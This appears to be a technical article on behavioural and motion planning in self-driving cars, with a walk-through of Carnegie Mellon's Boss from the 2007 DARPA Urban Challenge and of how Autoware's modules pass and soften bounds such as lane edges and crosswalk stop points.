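# Behavioural and motion planning in self-driving cars: why they are split, and when the motion layer may break the behavioural layer's bounds

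## Why planning is split into two layers

A self-driving car's software turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. One part, perception, estimates where the car is and what surrounds it. The rest works out what the car should do, and developers usually build it in layers. A behavioural planner makes discrete decisions, such as yielding to a cyclist, changing lane or stopping at a line. A motion planner then computes the car's exact path and speed. It receives the decisions as limits on where and how fast it may drive. Those limits usually leave it plenty of room, but occasionally a pedestrian steps out and the only manoeuvre that avoids hitting them would break a limit. Engineers disagree about what should happen then, and their answers depend a good deal on why they split planning into layers.

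### From a destination to a steering angle

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp et al., 2016) describes the usual chain of route planning, behavioural planning, motion planning and control. The route planner takes a destination and a map of the road network, and returns a sequence of waypoints. It treats the network as a graph in which each stretch of road has a weight, and looks for the route with the lowest total weight. The behavioural planner takes the waypoints, along with the road users, obstacles and signs that the perception system has detected, and returns a local task such as following the lane or turning right. At a stop line, for instance, it tells the car to stop, tracks the other vehicles and pedestrians at the junction, and lets the car go when its turn comes.

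The motion planner takes as input the task set by the behavioural layer, the car's estimated position and the free space around the car. It returns a path, which is a line on the ground, or a trajectory, which also attaches a time to each point of the line and so fixes the car's speed. A feedback controller then compares the car's movement with the trajectory and corrects the difference through the steering, throttle and brakes.

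Designs differ in what the behavioural planner passes to the motion planner. *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) describes a goal, which consists of a position and heading about 5 s ahead and the speed the car should have when it gets there. The team's own car, IARA, at the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Brazil, works this way, and its behavioural planner lowers the goal's speed for a red light or a busy crosswalk. In Bertha, a research car that drove itself 104 km through towns and countryside, the behavioural planner instead turned the road corridor, the obstacles and the rules for yielding and merging into constraints, and an optimizer searched for the best trajectory that satisfied them. A bound is a limit of this sort that the behavioural planner hands down, such as a lane edge, a stop point or a top speed.

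Paden and colleagues warn that the borders between the layers are blurred. IARA, for example, has an extra module between its motion planner and its controller, an obstacle avoider that simulates each trajectory and reduces the speed if the simulation ends in a crash. But *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still presents behaviour planning followed by motion planning as the conventional order.

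### What the split buys

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the behavioural planner has five options: speed up, slow down, change left, change right, or keep going. Four decisions in a row give 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences, and a fifth raises that to 3,125. Ideally, the planner would also test each sequence against several versions of the surrounding traffic, because other drivers have options too. A search this large is practical only if each candidate is coarse, which is why behavioural planners choose between manoeuvres such as lane changes rather than between steering angles.

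Even then, developers prune the possible action sequences. *EPSILON* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-layer planning system that was tested on a real car in dense city traffic. Its behavioural planner looks ahead through five actions of one second each, starting from the action already under way. It allows at most one change of action per plan, which the paper justifies by noting that human drivers do not usually switch back and forth within a single decision. With |A| possible actions and a plan h steps long, that leaves (|A| − 1)(h − 1) + 1 sequences. For five actions and five steps, this gives 17 sequences, compared with 625 in an unrestricted search.

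Finding the path within one choice is a different kind of problem. Take a car that can either accelerate into a gap between two vehicles or yield and follow. A trajectory halfway between the two may well end in a collision, so an optimizer that works by small improvements has no safe way across from one to the other. Once the choice stands, small changes of path bring small changes of cost, and optimization works well. EPSILON's motion planner builds a corridor in space and time around the behavioural planner's rough plan and fits a smooth curve f(t) inside it. For each segment, the optimizer minimizes

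J = w_s ∫ (f‴(t))² dt + w_f · (1/n) Σ (f(t_k) − r_k)²

The integral adds up squared jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting. The sum measures how far the curve strays from the n positions r_k that the behavioural planner proposed for the times t_k. The weights w_s and w_f set the balance between a smooth ride and staying close to those positions. Off-the-shelf solvers handle problems of this form efficiently. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019), a University of Waterloo study, divides the layers in the same way, on the grounds that procedural programs suit discrete actions and optimization suits continuous ones.

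Traffic rules also favour a separate upper layer. Driving manuals prescribe actions for situations, and Paden and colleagues point out that both the situations and the permitted actions are finite. This suits a finite state machine, a program with a fixed set of states and written rules for moving between them. Most teams in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars in a mock city, used one. IARA has a state machine just for pedestrians at crosswalks. Its rules use a few quantities, including the car's speed, its distance from the stop line, how long the crosswalk has been free, and whether the car has passed a point of no return. An engineer can read such a program and trace a bad decision to the rule that produced it. Ilievski and colleagues consider this the main attraction of programmed logic, but they doubt that state machines can handle the noise of real driving. The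 number of rules also grows quickly as situations become more complicated.

A car that reconsiders every choice each time it replans can also waver, because a tiny change in the sensor readings can change which of two nearly equal options it prefers. *The Irrational Machine* (2025), which deals with robots in general, calls this "action flip-flop" and defines it partly as the first step alternating repeatedly while the costs of the two best plans differ by only 1 to 3%. It happens in driving too. In a test in *Barrier-Enhanced Parallel Homotopic Trajectory Optimization for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2024), a baseline planner moved its target from lane 5 to lane 2 between consecutive decisions, 1.7 s into the test. Learned planners have a version of the problem. *Not All History Helps* (2026) shows the plans of one such system, MomAD, drifting further apart over three successive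 cycles.

Developers have found various ways to keep a planner from switching back and forth between decisions. Wang and colleagues hold each behaviour until the car has completed it. EPSILON begins every new search from the action under way. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a penalty for switching actions, and *The Irrational Machine* proposes slower replanning whenever no new observations arrive. Most of these methods make a decision harder to reverse, which helps when two lanes are equally good but is a problem when someone steps into the road.

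### Rates and horizons

The two layers need different planning horizons and replanning rates. A planner's horizon is how many seconds into the future it looks, and its replanning rate is how many times per second (Hz) it computes a new plan.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has moved 15 m since a decision made one second ago, and 1.5 m since a plan made 0.1 s ago. An error of 15 m rarely matters for a decision to keep the lane, but it matters a great deal for the gap between the front bumper and a child, which the motion planner has to get right. *A Survey on Hybrid Motion Planning Methods for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists the motion planner's update rate among the factors that determine how fast a self-driving car can travel.

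The planning horizon must be longer than the time the car needs to stop. From 15 m/s, at a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car takes 15 / 6 = 2.5 s to stop and travels 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 m. A planner that looks less than 2.5 s ahead cannot produce a plan that ends with the car at rest, so it cannot confirm that a stop is still possible.

Avoiding a collision can take less foresight, at least in simulation. In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) ran 6,600 simulated encounters between a car and a crossing pedestrian, with 22 prediction horizons from 0 to 20 s. Their planner used model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly optimizing over a limited horizon and carrying out only the first step each time. At 50 km/h, a horizon of 1.6 s prevented every collision. Part of the reason is probably that a car that has not yet braked covers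 its stopping distance in half the time it would take to stop. A planner with a short horizon can therefore detect the conflict, start braking, and finish the stop over the plans that follow. The simulated car also had perfect predictions and no sensor noise. But the ride was rough, and at 50 km/h the harshest braking did not become rarest until the horizon reached 10 s. For general use around crossing pedestrians, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues recommend a horizon of 11.8 s.

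Looking further ahead takes more computing time, though. They set their planner to run at 20 Hz on a desktop computer. In one run with a 10 s horizon, it slowed to between 12 and 20 Hz when it had to react to the pedestrian. With a 20 s horizon, it slowed to below 10 Hz, and the car's acceleration began to oscillate. Since one planner struggles to both look far ahead and replan quickly, two planners can divide the work, a coarse one with a long horizon and a fine one that replans often.

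Published figures for planning horizons and update rates vary a lot. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019) gives 5 to 10 s as the typical planning horizon and uses 10 s. EPSILON's behavioural planner looks 5 s ahead. Badue and colleagues cite an Audi whose controller hardware ran at 200 Hz. Updates are much slower in *PlanAgent* (2024), where a language model interprets the scene and writes the settings for a conventional planner. In a simulation that ran at 10 Hz, PlanAgent drove best when it called the language model every 2 s.

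An upper layer can do better when it runs more slowly than the layer below it. In robot navigation, *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning* (2025) put a learned layer on top of a 10 Hz planner to adjust its settings, and found that the learned layer trained better at 1 Hz than at 10 Hz. When both ran at 10 Hz, the robot carried out only a short piece of each trajectory before the settings changed again, too short to show the settings' effect. But a two-layer planner doesn't need a slower upper layer. Ding and colleagues designed both of EPSILON's layers to run at 20 Hz.

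### One planner or two

Splitting planning into two layers also has drawbacks, which Ilievski and colleagues describe. In what they call a separated design, the behavioural planner picks a manoeuvre and the motion planner refines it. This is simple, but the planners duplicate work, because the behavioural planner may have to solve part of the trajectory problem itself to avoid ordering a manoeuvre that the motion planner cannot carry out safely. Even then, the two can reach conflicting solutions, because the behavioural planner typically solves a looser version of the problem. For example, a behavioural planner that ignores steering limits may choose a lane change that the motion planner cannot carry out within those limits.

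Some developers reverse the order, with software that generates many candidate paths and then selects the manoeuvre whose path scores best. This bases the decision on the exact path the car will drive, but the software must compute many paths that it then discards. An integrated design partly or wholly removes the boundary between the layers, typically by training a system that selects manoeuvres implicitly as it plans. Such systems need large labelled datasets and sophisticated simulators, and people cannot read their decision logic as they can read a state machine.

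Sadat and colleagues describe this conflict at their own company. The two planners had been developed separately and had different objectives, so a change to the behavioural planner could disrupt a carefully tuned motion planner, and the final trajectory could differ significantly from the one the behavioural planner had proposed. Engineers spent much of their time retuning. Sadat and colleagues' solution keeps both planners but gives them the same cost function. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls full integration the perfect solution, but notes that actual implementations widely use rules to simplify the motion planner's task. The review also states that a behavioural decision must be feasible for the motion planner. Most of the trouble in the separated design comes from this requirement.

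### A pedestrian and 0.4 metres

Suppose a car is keeping its lane at 15 m/s, with 0.5 m between its side and the lane line. A pedestrian steps out from the kerb. To steer clear of the pedestrian, the car would have to move 0.9 m sideways, which would put it 0.4 m over the line. The behavioural planner's current decision is to keep the lane, and the line is one of its bounds.

Braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop in its lane if the pedestrian appears more than about 19 m ahead. If the pedestrian appears at 15 m, the car is still moving at 6.7 m/s when it reaches them. Moving 0.9 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes about 0.8 s, or 12 m of road. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes or steering. Between roughly 12 and 19 m, then, the car can avoid the pedestrian by swerving but not by braking alone.

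The motion planner's response at 15 m depends on whether its designers made the line a hard or a soft constraint. Every accepted plan must satisfy a hard constraint. If the line and the ban on hitting people are both hard, no plan can satisfy both, so the problem is infeasible and the planner returns no plan. A plan may break a soft constraint, but doing so adds a penalty to the objective that the planner minimises, often through a slack variable, which measures the size of the breach. If the line is soft, the planner weighs crossing it by 0.4 m against everything else in the objective and returns the plan with the lowest total.

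Real planners combine hard limits with penalties. Sadat and colleagues' planner discards any trajectory that exceeds the car's physical limits on acceleration or curvature. A trajectory that comes too close to the lane edge is penalized instead, and the penalty grows with the square of the violation. When the software predicts that a pedestrian will cross the lane or be close to its edge, it places a stop point at a safe distance and penalizes any trajectory that goes past that point, including one that would steer around the pedestrian.

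Several responses are open to the car's software, and designers can combine them:

- The car can brake in its lane. This respects the line and, at 15 m, lowers the speed of the impact.
- It can cross the line by 0.4 m, into whatever space or traffic lies there. If a fast layer or a separate system does this against the standing decision, in order to avoid a collision, that is an override.
- The motion planner can report failure and request a new decision. EPSILON does this: when its optimizer finds no feasible solution, an error goes back to the behavioural planner. The wait depends on the upper layer's rate, and costs up to 15 m of travel at 1 Hz or 0.75 m at 20 Hz.
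- The planners can give way to a safety monitor, a component outside them that checks the plan or the scene and can block or replace the plan. The replacement may be a fallback manoeuvre, a prepared safe action that is usually a controlled stop. EPSILON has a simple arrangement of this kind, in which automatic emergency braking takes over if the behavioural planner finds no safe option.

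## Boss: orders passed down one way

Carnegie Mellon University's Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe, won the DARPA Urban Challenge in 2007. When its motion planner could find no acceptable path, it reported failure and the behavioural planner picked a new goal. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes the design and the mistakes the car made at the event. The final covered 85 km of roads, junctions and parking lots on a former air force base, with 11 driverless cars and about 50 driven by people. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and Boss drove at up to 48 km/h. It finished in 4 hours and 10 minutes, 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's car.

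### Goals and trajectories

Boss had the usual route, behavioural and motion planners. Its route planner worked out the way to the next checkpoint from every waypoint on the map, so a new route was ready if the car missed a turn. The behavioural planner followed this route by sending the motion planner one goal after another. On a road, the goal was a location in a lane, sent with a message that set the lane to track, the speed and the acceleration. In a parking lot, the goal was a position and heading.

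On a road, the motion planner drew a curve along the centre of the chosen lane. It placed a row of target points a fixed distance ahead, some on the curve and some to either side, and computed two trajectories to each. One began with the car's current steering, and the other began with an abrupt change in steering so that the car could swerve quickly. The speed along each trajectory depended on the top speed set by the behavioural planner, the road's speed limit, the sharpness of the bend and the speed required at the goal, which was zero at a stop line. The planner then scored the trajectories on their distance from obstacles and from the centre of the lane, their smoothness and some other measures, and the car followed the best one.

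To compute a trajectory, the planner described the steering as a smooth curve through three curvature values, κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂, over a length s_f. It fixed κ₀ in advance, which left three unknowns, p = (κ₁, κ₂, s_f), to match the three things that mattered at the far end: two position coordinates and the heading. The planner simulated the car's movement for a first guess at p and measured C(p), the gap between the target and the place where the simulated car ended up. It then corrected the guess by

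Δp = −[∂C/∂p]⁻¹ C(p)

and repeated this until the gap was small enough. The simulation included limits on the car's turning radius, steering speed, acceleration and braking, so the real car could follow the result.

Urmson and colleagues give no replanning rate for either planner. *A Behavioral Planning Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a later paper by Wei, Snider and colleagues from the same university, reports that Boss generated 20 to 50 trajectories ending 10 to 30 m ahead. At 48 km/h, a car covers 30 m in a little over two seconds. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 15 m to stop from that speed, so a 30 m horizon was long enough for an emergency stop.

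### One lane change

Suppose that Boss was driving at 10 m/s in the right-hand lane of a one-way road and its next checkpoint was in the left-hand lane. The behavioural planner first worked out how much road it had left for the lane change. If a slower car was ahead, the limit was the point where Boss would catch up with it:

d = v₀d₀ / (v₀ − v₁)

Here v₀ is Boss's speed, v₁ the other car's speed and d₀ the distance between them. With the other car 40 m ahead and moving at 5 m/s, Boss had 80 m. A road blockage, the end of the lane or the checkpoint could shorten that distance.

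The planner then examined the gaps in the left-hand lane. Two cars there made three possible slots: ahead of both, between them and behind both. A slot had to leave about one vehicle length of space for every 16 km/h of speed. Boss also had to be able to match the speed of the neighbouring cars without losing that space, and then reach the checkpoint at the required speed. On a one-way road, the planner chose the foremost slot that met these conditions. On a two-way road, where Boss used the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle, the planner chose the nearest one so that Boss could leave that lane as soon as possible.

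Once it had chosen, the behavioural planner set the left-hand lane as the one to track. The motion planner followed it as it would any other lane, except that the centre line lay to one side of the car.

The behavioural planner made its decision before any trajectory existed, so it used a fixed distance of 12 m for every lane change. The team set this constant by experiment and kept it "for simplicity's sake". But the distance depends on speed. If the lanes are 3.5 m apart and the car accelerates sideways at no more than 3 m/s², moving over and straightening up takes about 2.2 s. In that time the car travels 12 m at 20 km/h and 29 m at 48 km/h.

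### One intersection

At a junction with stop lines, the behavioural planner had to work out whose turn it was. Boss's tracking software sometimes lost a car for a moment or registered one car as several, so the planner monitored a zone at each stop line instead of following individual cars. The zone reached 3 m back from the line, with a metre of padding, and the planner recorded when a front bumper entered it. The first car to arrive went first. To settle near-ties, the planner shifted the arrival times of cars on the right half a second earlier and those of cars on the left half a second later.

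If Boss also had to merge into moving traffic, the planner computed how long a gap it needed:

T_required = max(T_action, T_accelerate) + T_delay + T_spacing

T_action is the time to cross the junction and enter the new lane, and T_accelerate is the time to reach that lane's speed. Both assume gentle acceleration from rest. The other two terms allow for delays in the system and for the space between vehicles. With T_action at 4 s, T_accelerate at 6 s, the delay term at 0.5 s and the spacing term at 1 s, Boss needed a gap of 7.5 s.

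As a precaution, the planner added one standard deviation to an approaching car's measured speed. A car 95 m away at a measured 12 m/s would arrive in 7.9 s, which is just long enough, but if the standard deviation was 1 m/s, the predicted arrival fell to 7.3 s and Boss waited. Even when a gap was long enough, it had to stay so for a full second, in case the tracker had briefly lost a car.

The behavioural planner waited until then to send a goal on the far side of the junction, and the motion planner fitted trajectories to a smooth path leading there. If another vehicle blocked the way out, Boss waited up to 15 s for it to clear before considering another route.

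### When no path was acceptable

The motion planner could report that it had failed to reach a goal. The behavioural planner also declared a failure if the car had not moved 10 m towards the goal in 90 s. Each failure raised a recovery level, and higher levels led to riskier goals.

The team called the recovery sequence for roads "shimmy". The behavioural planner set a goal about 20 m ahead, then others further on, out to about 40 m. If those failed, it set one 10 m behind the car, so that Boss would back up and see the obstacle from another angle. If a second round of forward goals also failed, it ordered a U-turn. On a one-way road, it instead kept trying goals further ahead and dropped the requirement to stay near the lane.

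Junctions and parking lots had similar sequences. At a junction, the first step was to let the motion planner use the whole junction instead of one smooth path through it. If Boss had not moved a metre in five minutes, a separate routine sent it to a nearby spot chosen partly at random.

In normal driving, the lane edge worked as a hard constraint, and the motion planner failed if it could not get past an obstacle inside the lane. During recovery, the edge became a soft constraint because the motion planner switched to a search method that could use oncoming lanes, though the team had biased it against them. The behavioural planner made this switch only after a failure. This suited a stuck car, but it would have done little for a pedestrian stepping out 15 m ahead of a moving car, which would have only about a second to respond.

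Two incidents during qualifying show how the scheme worked. In the first, Boss came up behind two cars parked at the edge of the road. Because of pessimistic settings, the motion planner found no room to pass within the lane and reported failure. A bug then put the recovery goal about 30 m behind the car, and Boss reversed until officials paused it. In the second, a map error made other vehicles falsely appear to be heading into Boss's lane. Boss stopped for about 20 s, then crossed the centre line for a while during its recovery to avoid the false conflict.

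In the final, Boss queued behind a car at a stop line and did not move when that car drove off. Another bug had kept the planner from updating the positions of moving vehicles before a quick check that the goal was free, so every attempt to plan a path there failed. The behavioural planner received reports of the failures, but not the reason for them. It eventually chose a U-turn, and the detour added 2.7 km.

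The motion planner could still act quickly within its limits. When the perception system got the direction of an oncoming vehicle wrong, Boss swerved and braked without a new decision from the behavioural layer, and came very close to a concrete barrier. Officials happened to pause the race at that moment. Afterwards the planner could find no safe movement because the barrier was too near, and the car turned its wheels almost on the spot for about a minute, until its position estimate shifted by 2 cm.

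Urmson and colleagues consider the recovery system a key part of Boss's win, but concede that it was slow and complicated. They estimate that calling on a human helper three times would have saved about 15 minutes.

### The case against one-way orders

The best-known objection to this design is that the behavioural planner commits the car to a manoeuvre without seeing the resulting trajectory. The *Planning Architecture Rationale* for Autoware, an open-source driving system, reviews the Urban Challenge designs and settles on a mixture of Boss's and another. It argues that a behavioural planner like Boss's can make only "conservative" decisions. The planner can order a lane change when the target lane is obviously clear, but not when success depends on the exact path.

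Wei and colleagues add that the motion planner cannot revise the behavioural planner's decision. In their example, the behavioural planner decides to pass a slow vehicle by using the oncoming lane, and sets a speed and a time window. The motion planner then has to slow down for a sharp bend. Suppose the pass should have taken 6 s at 12 m/s, but the bend holds the car to 8 m/s. The pass now takes 9 s, and an oncoming car at 12 m/s comes 36 m closer than the decision allowed for. The behavioural planner left too little margin in this case, which helps explain the caution, since a wide margin on every decision is the obvious protection against one that may turn out worse than it looked.

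Boss's motion planner did report failures back, but only after the behavioural planner had issued the goal. There is little sign that caution slowed Boss much in the race. It averaged 22.5 km/h, and Urmson and colleagues estimated from simulation that it could have averaged at most 26.2 km/h. The delays they describe came mainly from false obstacles, a bad map and bugs. The objection is stronger in faster, denser traffic. At 30 m/s, a trajectory that ends 30 m ahead lasts one second. Wei and colleagues write that Boss's planner had difficulty with smooth lane changes and with passing moving obstacles at highway speeds.

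### Feedback from below

Victor Tango, the Virginia Tech team, kept the two planners but had the motion planner report to the behavioural planner whether a decision was achievable. According to Autoware, this overcomes the weakness in Boss's design, because the behavioural planner can take the trajectory into account. Mitsubishi Electric's researchers later centred a design on checking feasibility before issuing a command, which serves the same purpose.

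Autoware's developers expected a drawback, however. The two planners have to exchange a lot of detail, and each new traffic rule may make them more dependent on each other, until nobody can replace one without rewriting the other. That matters a great deal for open-source software, which people in many countries adapt to their own rules, and less for a team building one car for one race. Feedback also takes time to arrive. *The VictorTango Architecture for Autonomous Navigation in the DARPA Urban Challenge* (2012) analyses how communication delays affected the car's decisions.

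Victor Tango's car, Odin, finished third, 26 minutes behind Boss. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of feedback, because the cars differed in many other ways and a GPS error made Odin drive partly off the road for some of the course.

### Planning the decision and the path together

Wei and colleagues' own proposal, published in 2014, gives the behavioural planner a forecast of the car's movement. A first stage computes a smooth path and speed for an empty road. The behavioural planner then generates candidate strategies for the next 15 s, each pairing a sideways offset with a time gap to the car in front. For each candidate, it simulates how the car's steering and speed controllers would respond, including a measured delay of 0.39 s, and how surrounding drivers would adjust their speed. It adds up the cost over the simulated period,

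C = Σ_t (μ₁C_progress + μ₂C_comfort + μ₃C_safety + μ₄C_fuel)

and chooses the cheapest strategy. The weights μ set the importance of each term. There is no separate motion planner below to disagree, because the winning strategy goes straight to the controllers.

Wei and colleagues compared how this planner and one that searched a grid of positions and times chose speeds in 1,000 randomly generated traffic scenarios. Theirs evaluated 10 candidates instead of 512 and took 32 ms instead of 326 ms, enough to replan about 30 times a second rather than about 3. The chosen plans were nearly equal in quality, with an average cost of 608 against 626, a small difference given standard deviations of 502 and 285. The test supports the claim about computing time, but it did not compare the new design with a two-layer planner like Boss's, so it could not show whether access to the trajectory leads to better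 decisions. On the road, the team mainly checked that the simulated speed matched the real car's, and they called for more testing.

Tianyu Gu, also at Carnegie Mellon, had the motion planner choose the manoeuvre. In *On-Road Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu and Dolan (2012) first searched space and time for a coarse trajectory, which determined whether the car would pass or follow, and then looked for a smooth trajectory close to it. They reported robust performance in several difficult scenarios, all simulated.

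*On-Road Trajectory Planning for General Autonomous Driving with Enhanced Tunability* (Gu, Dolan and Lee, 2014) extended the horizon for swerving around obstacles to 200 m. It also divided the work into phases again, because a single cost covering everything had proved hard to tune, and weights that worked in one situation failed in others. A separate behavioural module supplied the start and end points of a lane change, so the paper combined less than its predecessor had.

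Autoware's developers took their example of fully combined planning from Gu's 2017 doctoral thesis. They accepted that Gu's approach allows bolder decisions than Boss's design, but noted that it concentrates on lane changes. They doubted that one optimization could also handle traffic lights and crosswalks, and said users would find it hard to add their own constraints.

Later work had a similarly narrow scope. In *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) repeated Wei and colleagues' objection and observed that human drivers confirm a lane change is feasible before deciding on it. They evaluated the decision and the trajectory with one cost function, using weights learned from drivers on Beijing motorways. But they covered only optional lane changes and left those the route requires to a higher layer.

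None of these proposals settles what a car should do when every normal plan fails. Gu, Dolan and Lee's planner assigns infinite cost to collisions, so it rejects any trajectory that leads to one, and sometimes no trajectory remains. They write that the car then needs an emergency planner, which is outside the paper's scope. Without one, if the phase that deals with traffic finds no valid plan, it passes on the path computed for an empty road, which they say results in a collision.

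## Autoware: how bounds are passed in open-source software

Autoware's developers publish the messages that its planners exchange and many of the default settings, which is more than companies usually reveal about their own cars. Anyone can therefore trace a bound from the behavioural planner to the final trajectory and see which modules may tighten or break it.

### Between Boss and Apollo

Autoware's developers liked Boss's one-way flow of commands because Boss handled every traffic rule in the behavioural layer, so developers in other countries could adapt to local rules by changing only that layer.

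They also studied version 5.0 of Apollo, the open driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo splits its behavioural planner into scenarios, such as lane following, intersections and parking. A selector picks the scenario, which uses libraries of "deciders" and "optimizers" to produce the plan. Engineers can tune each scenario separately and give it a suitable optimizer, which makes new traffic rules easier to add.

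The selector is the drawback because driving situations overlap. For example, a junction can have both traffic lights and a crosswalk, and Autoware's developers feared that they would have to write combined scenarios. If every combination needed its own scenario, three features would require seven scenarios and four would require 15.

Autoware's developers settled on a hybrid, with Apollo's scenarios on top and Boss's layers inside them. The two scenarios are lane driving and parking, and the convention is to add another only when planning needs a different "paradigm". In lane driving, the map supplies the shape of the lane, but the planner has to run often because the car is moving fast. Parking involves awkward reversing manoeuvres but leaves more time to compute them. The developers regarded traffic lights, crosswalks and yielding as essentially one problem, choosing a speed along a lane,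 so a single scheme could cover them all. They expected to add highway and emergency scenarios later, but the current planner still has only the original two.

### The chain of modules

The Autoware Foundation's *Planning component design* sets out the current rule-based planner. In lane driving, a plan passes through these main modules in order:

| Module | Layer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour path planner | Behavioural | Sets the path and the drivable area, including lane changes and room to pass parked vehicles |
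| Behaviour velocity planner | Behavioural | Adds stop points and speed limits for traffic lights, crosswalks and junctions |
| Path optimizer | Motion | Reshapes the path within the drivable area and keeps the speeds it received |
| Motion velocity planner | Motion | Adds stop points and lower speeds for obstacles |
| Velocity smoother | Final speed planning | Computes a speed profile from all the limits |
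| Planning validator | Safety monitor | Checks the trajectory before the controller receives it |

The behavioural layer sends the motion layer a path whose points are about a metre apart, each with a rough position and speed. The same message carries a left and a right bound, which mark the edges of the drivable area. The finished trajectory is usually 10 s long, with a point every 0.1 s.

### How firm the edges are

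The path optimizer treats the edges of the drivable area as soft constraints. It represents the car as a few circles of radius r and looks for a sideways position y for each circle that satisfies

b_l + r − λ ≤ y ≤ b_u − r + λ

Here b_l and b_u are the positions of the two edges, and λ is a slack variable that cannot be negative. The optimizer adds w·λ to an objective that also penalizes sharp steering and straying from the behavioural planner's path.

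Suppose the behavioural planner has cut a parked van out of the drivable area, and the car must move 0.9 m off its original path to stay inside. If we ignore steering and give straying from the path a weight of 1, the motion planner minimises y² + w(0.9 − y) at one point. Here y is the distance the car moves, up to 0.9 m, and w is the weight an engineer has chosen for breaking the bound. If w is 1, the minimum is at y = 0.5, and the car breaks the bound by 0.4 m. If w is 1.8 or more, the car moves the full 0.9 m and stays inside.

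According to the Foundation's *Path optimizer* page, the constraints are soft because of errors in the model, so the module has to check the result afterwards. If the new path leaves the drivable area, or the optimization fails, the module goes back to its previous trajectory and inserts a stop at the point where the car would first leave the area. But the page's parameter table lists this stop as off by default, so a team that keeps the defaults may have a soft drivable-area boundary without the stop as a backup.

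The motion planner can also move an edge before it starts optimizing. According to the Foundation's *Model predictive trajectory* page, the behavioural module ignores the car's width and sometimes supplies an area too narrow for the car. The motion planner then widens the area to the car's width plus a margin, 0.2 m by default. It cannot distinguish road edges from obstacle edges. This is a serious limitation in an emergency, when it may be acceptable to cross a painted line to avoid hitting a van, because the optimizer has no basis for relaxing one edge before the other.

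The only hard constraint the page names is that the trajectory just in front of the car must match the previous plan, which keeps the steering steady. For the same reason, when an obstacle suddenly changes the drivable area, the planner keeps the old edges close to the car for up to 1 s by default. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car at 15 m/s, the motion planner could be using the old edges until impact. These rules suit a car passing a parked van, but they make a last-moment swerve unlikely.

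### A crosswalk stop

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and a pedestrian is approaching a crosswalk 40 m ahead. The behaviour velocity planner has a module for crosswalks, which compares the time the car needs to reach the possible collision point, t_car, with the time the pedestrian needs, t_ped. With the margins that the Foundation's *Crosswalk* page uses as an example, the car keeps going if

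t_car + 4 s < t_ped

because it will be well past before the pedestrian arrives. It also keeps going if t_ped + 13 s < t_car, because the pedestrian will have crossed long before. Otherwise, the module adds a stop point.

The crosswalk module can only estimate when the car will arrive, since later modules have not yet planned its speed. It assumes that the speed will stay constant, which the Foundation lists as a known cause of decisions that are too aggressive or too cautious. At a constant 10 m/s, the car would arrive in 4 s. If the pedestrian needs 9 s, the module lets the car continue. But if the motion planner then slows the car behind other traffic, so that it takes 6 s, the margin is too small and the car should have yielded. Autoware has the same weakness as Boss on a smaller scale, although it can correct the decision when it next replans.

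If the car has to yield, the module initially sets the stop point at the stop line, or at a preferred distance before the predicted collision point if that is nearer to the car. It then adjusts the stop point according to how hard the car would have to brake. Suppose the line is 4 m before the crosswalk, the last permitted stopping place is 1 m before it, and the preferred deceleration is 2 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop at that rate. If the crosswalk is at least 29 m away, the car can stop at the line. If it is between 26 and 29 m away, the module moves the stop point past the line to keep the deceleration at 2 m/s². If it is less than 26 m away, the module puts the stop point 1 m before the crosswalk and the car has to brake harder.

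The module can also be set to cancel the stop if the braking would be too hard. With the limit at 4 m/s², it would cancel the stop for any crosswalk less than 13.5 m away. The behavioural planner then withdraws its own bound because the car can no longer keep within it comfortably. The module also ignores pedestrians who have a red light, so later modules have to handle anyone who crosses anyway.

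The velocity smoother turns the stop point into a speed profile, and it treats speed limits as soft too. The Foundation's *Velocity Smoother* page gives default penalty weights of 100,000 for breaking speed limits, 5,000 for acceleration limits and 1,000 for jerk limits. Because the speed weight is so large, the optimizer tends to plan less comfortable braking rather than run past a stop point. If the limits leave too little room to stop, the optimizer keeps the total violation as small as it can, and the module can report a planned speed above 1.389 m/s (5 km/h) at the stop point.

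### An obstacle after the stop point

The motion velocity planner can tighten the behavioural planner's bound by adding an earlier stop point. If it is set to keep 5 m from a pedestrian on the crosswalk but the behavioural planner's stop point is only 4 m from them, the car would stop a metre short of that point. The crosswalk module counts the car as having yielded only once it stops close enough to the stop point, so the two modules could deadlock. To avoid this, the motion module uses a smaller gap when the behavioural planner has already set a stop. The Foundation's *Road User Stop* page gives defaults of 5 m for the normal gap and 3 m for the smaller one.

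Now suppose the car has slowed to 8 m/s and is 20 m from its crosswalk stop point when a box falls off a trailer 12 m ahead. With a 5 m gap, the motion planner's new stop point is 7 m away, and stopping there takes a deceleration of 8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 4.6 m/s². According to the Foundation's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* page, the module cancels the stop if the required deceleration exceeds a limit, because the package is not meant for sudden emergency braking.

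With a limit of 4 m/s², the module would cancel the stop in this example, even though the car could stop just short of the box at about 2.7 m/s² if it did not keep the gap. The crosswalk stop point still applies, but it lies beyond the box. Another option caps the deceleration, which moves the stop closer to the obstacle, and is on by default in the module for road users.

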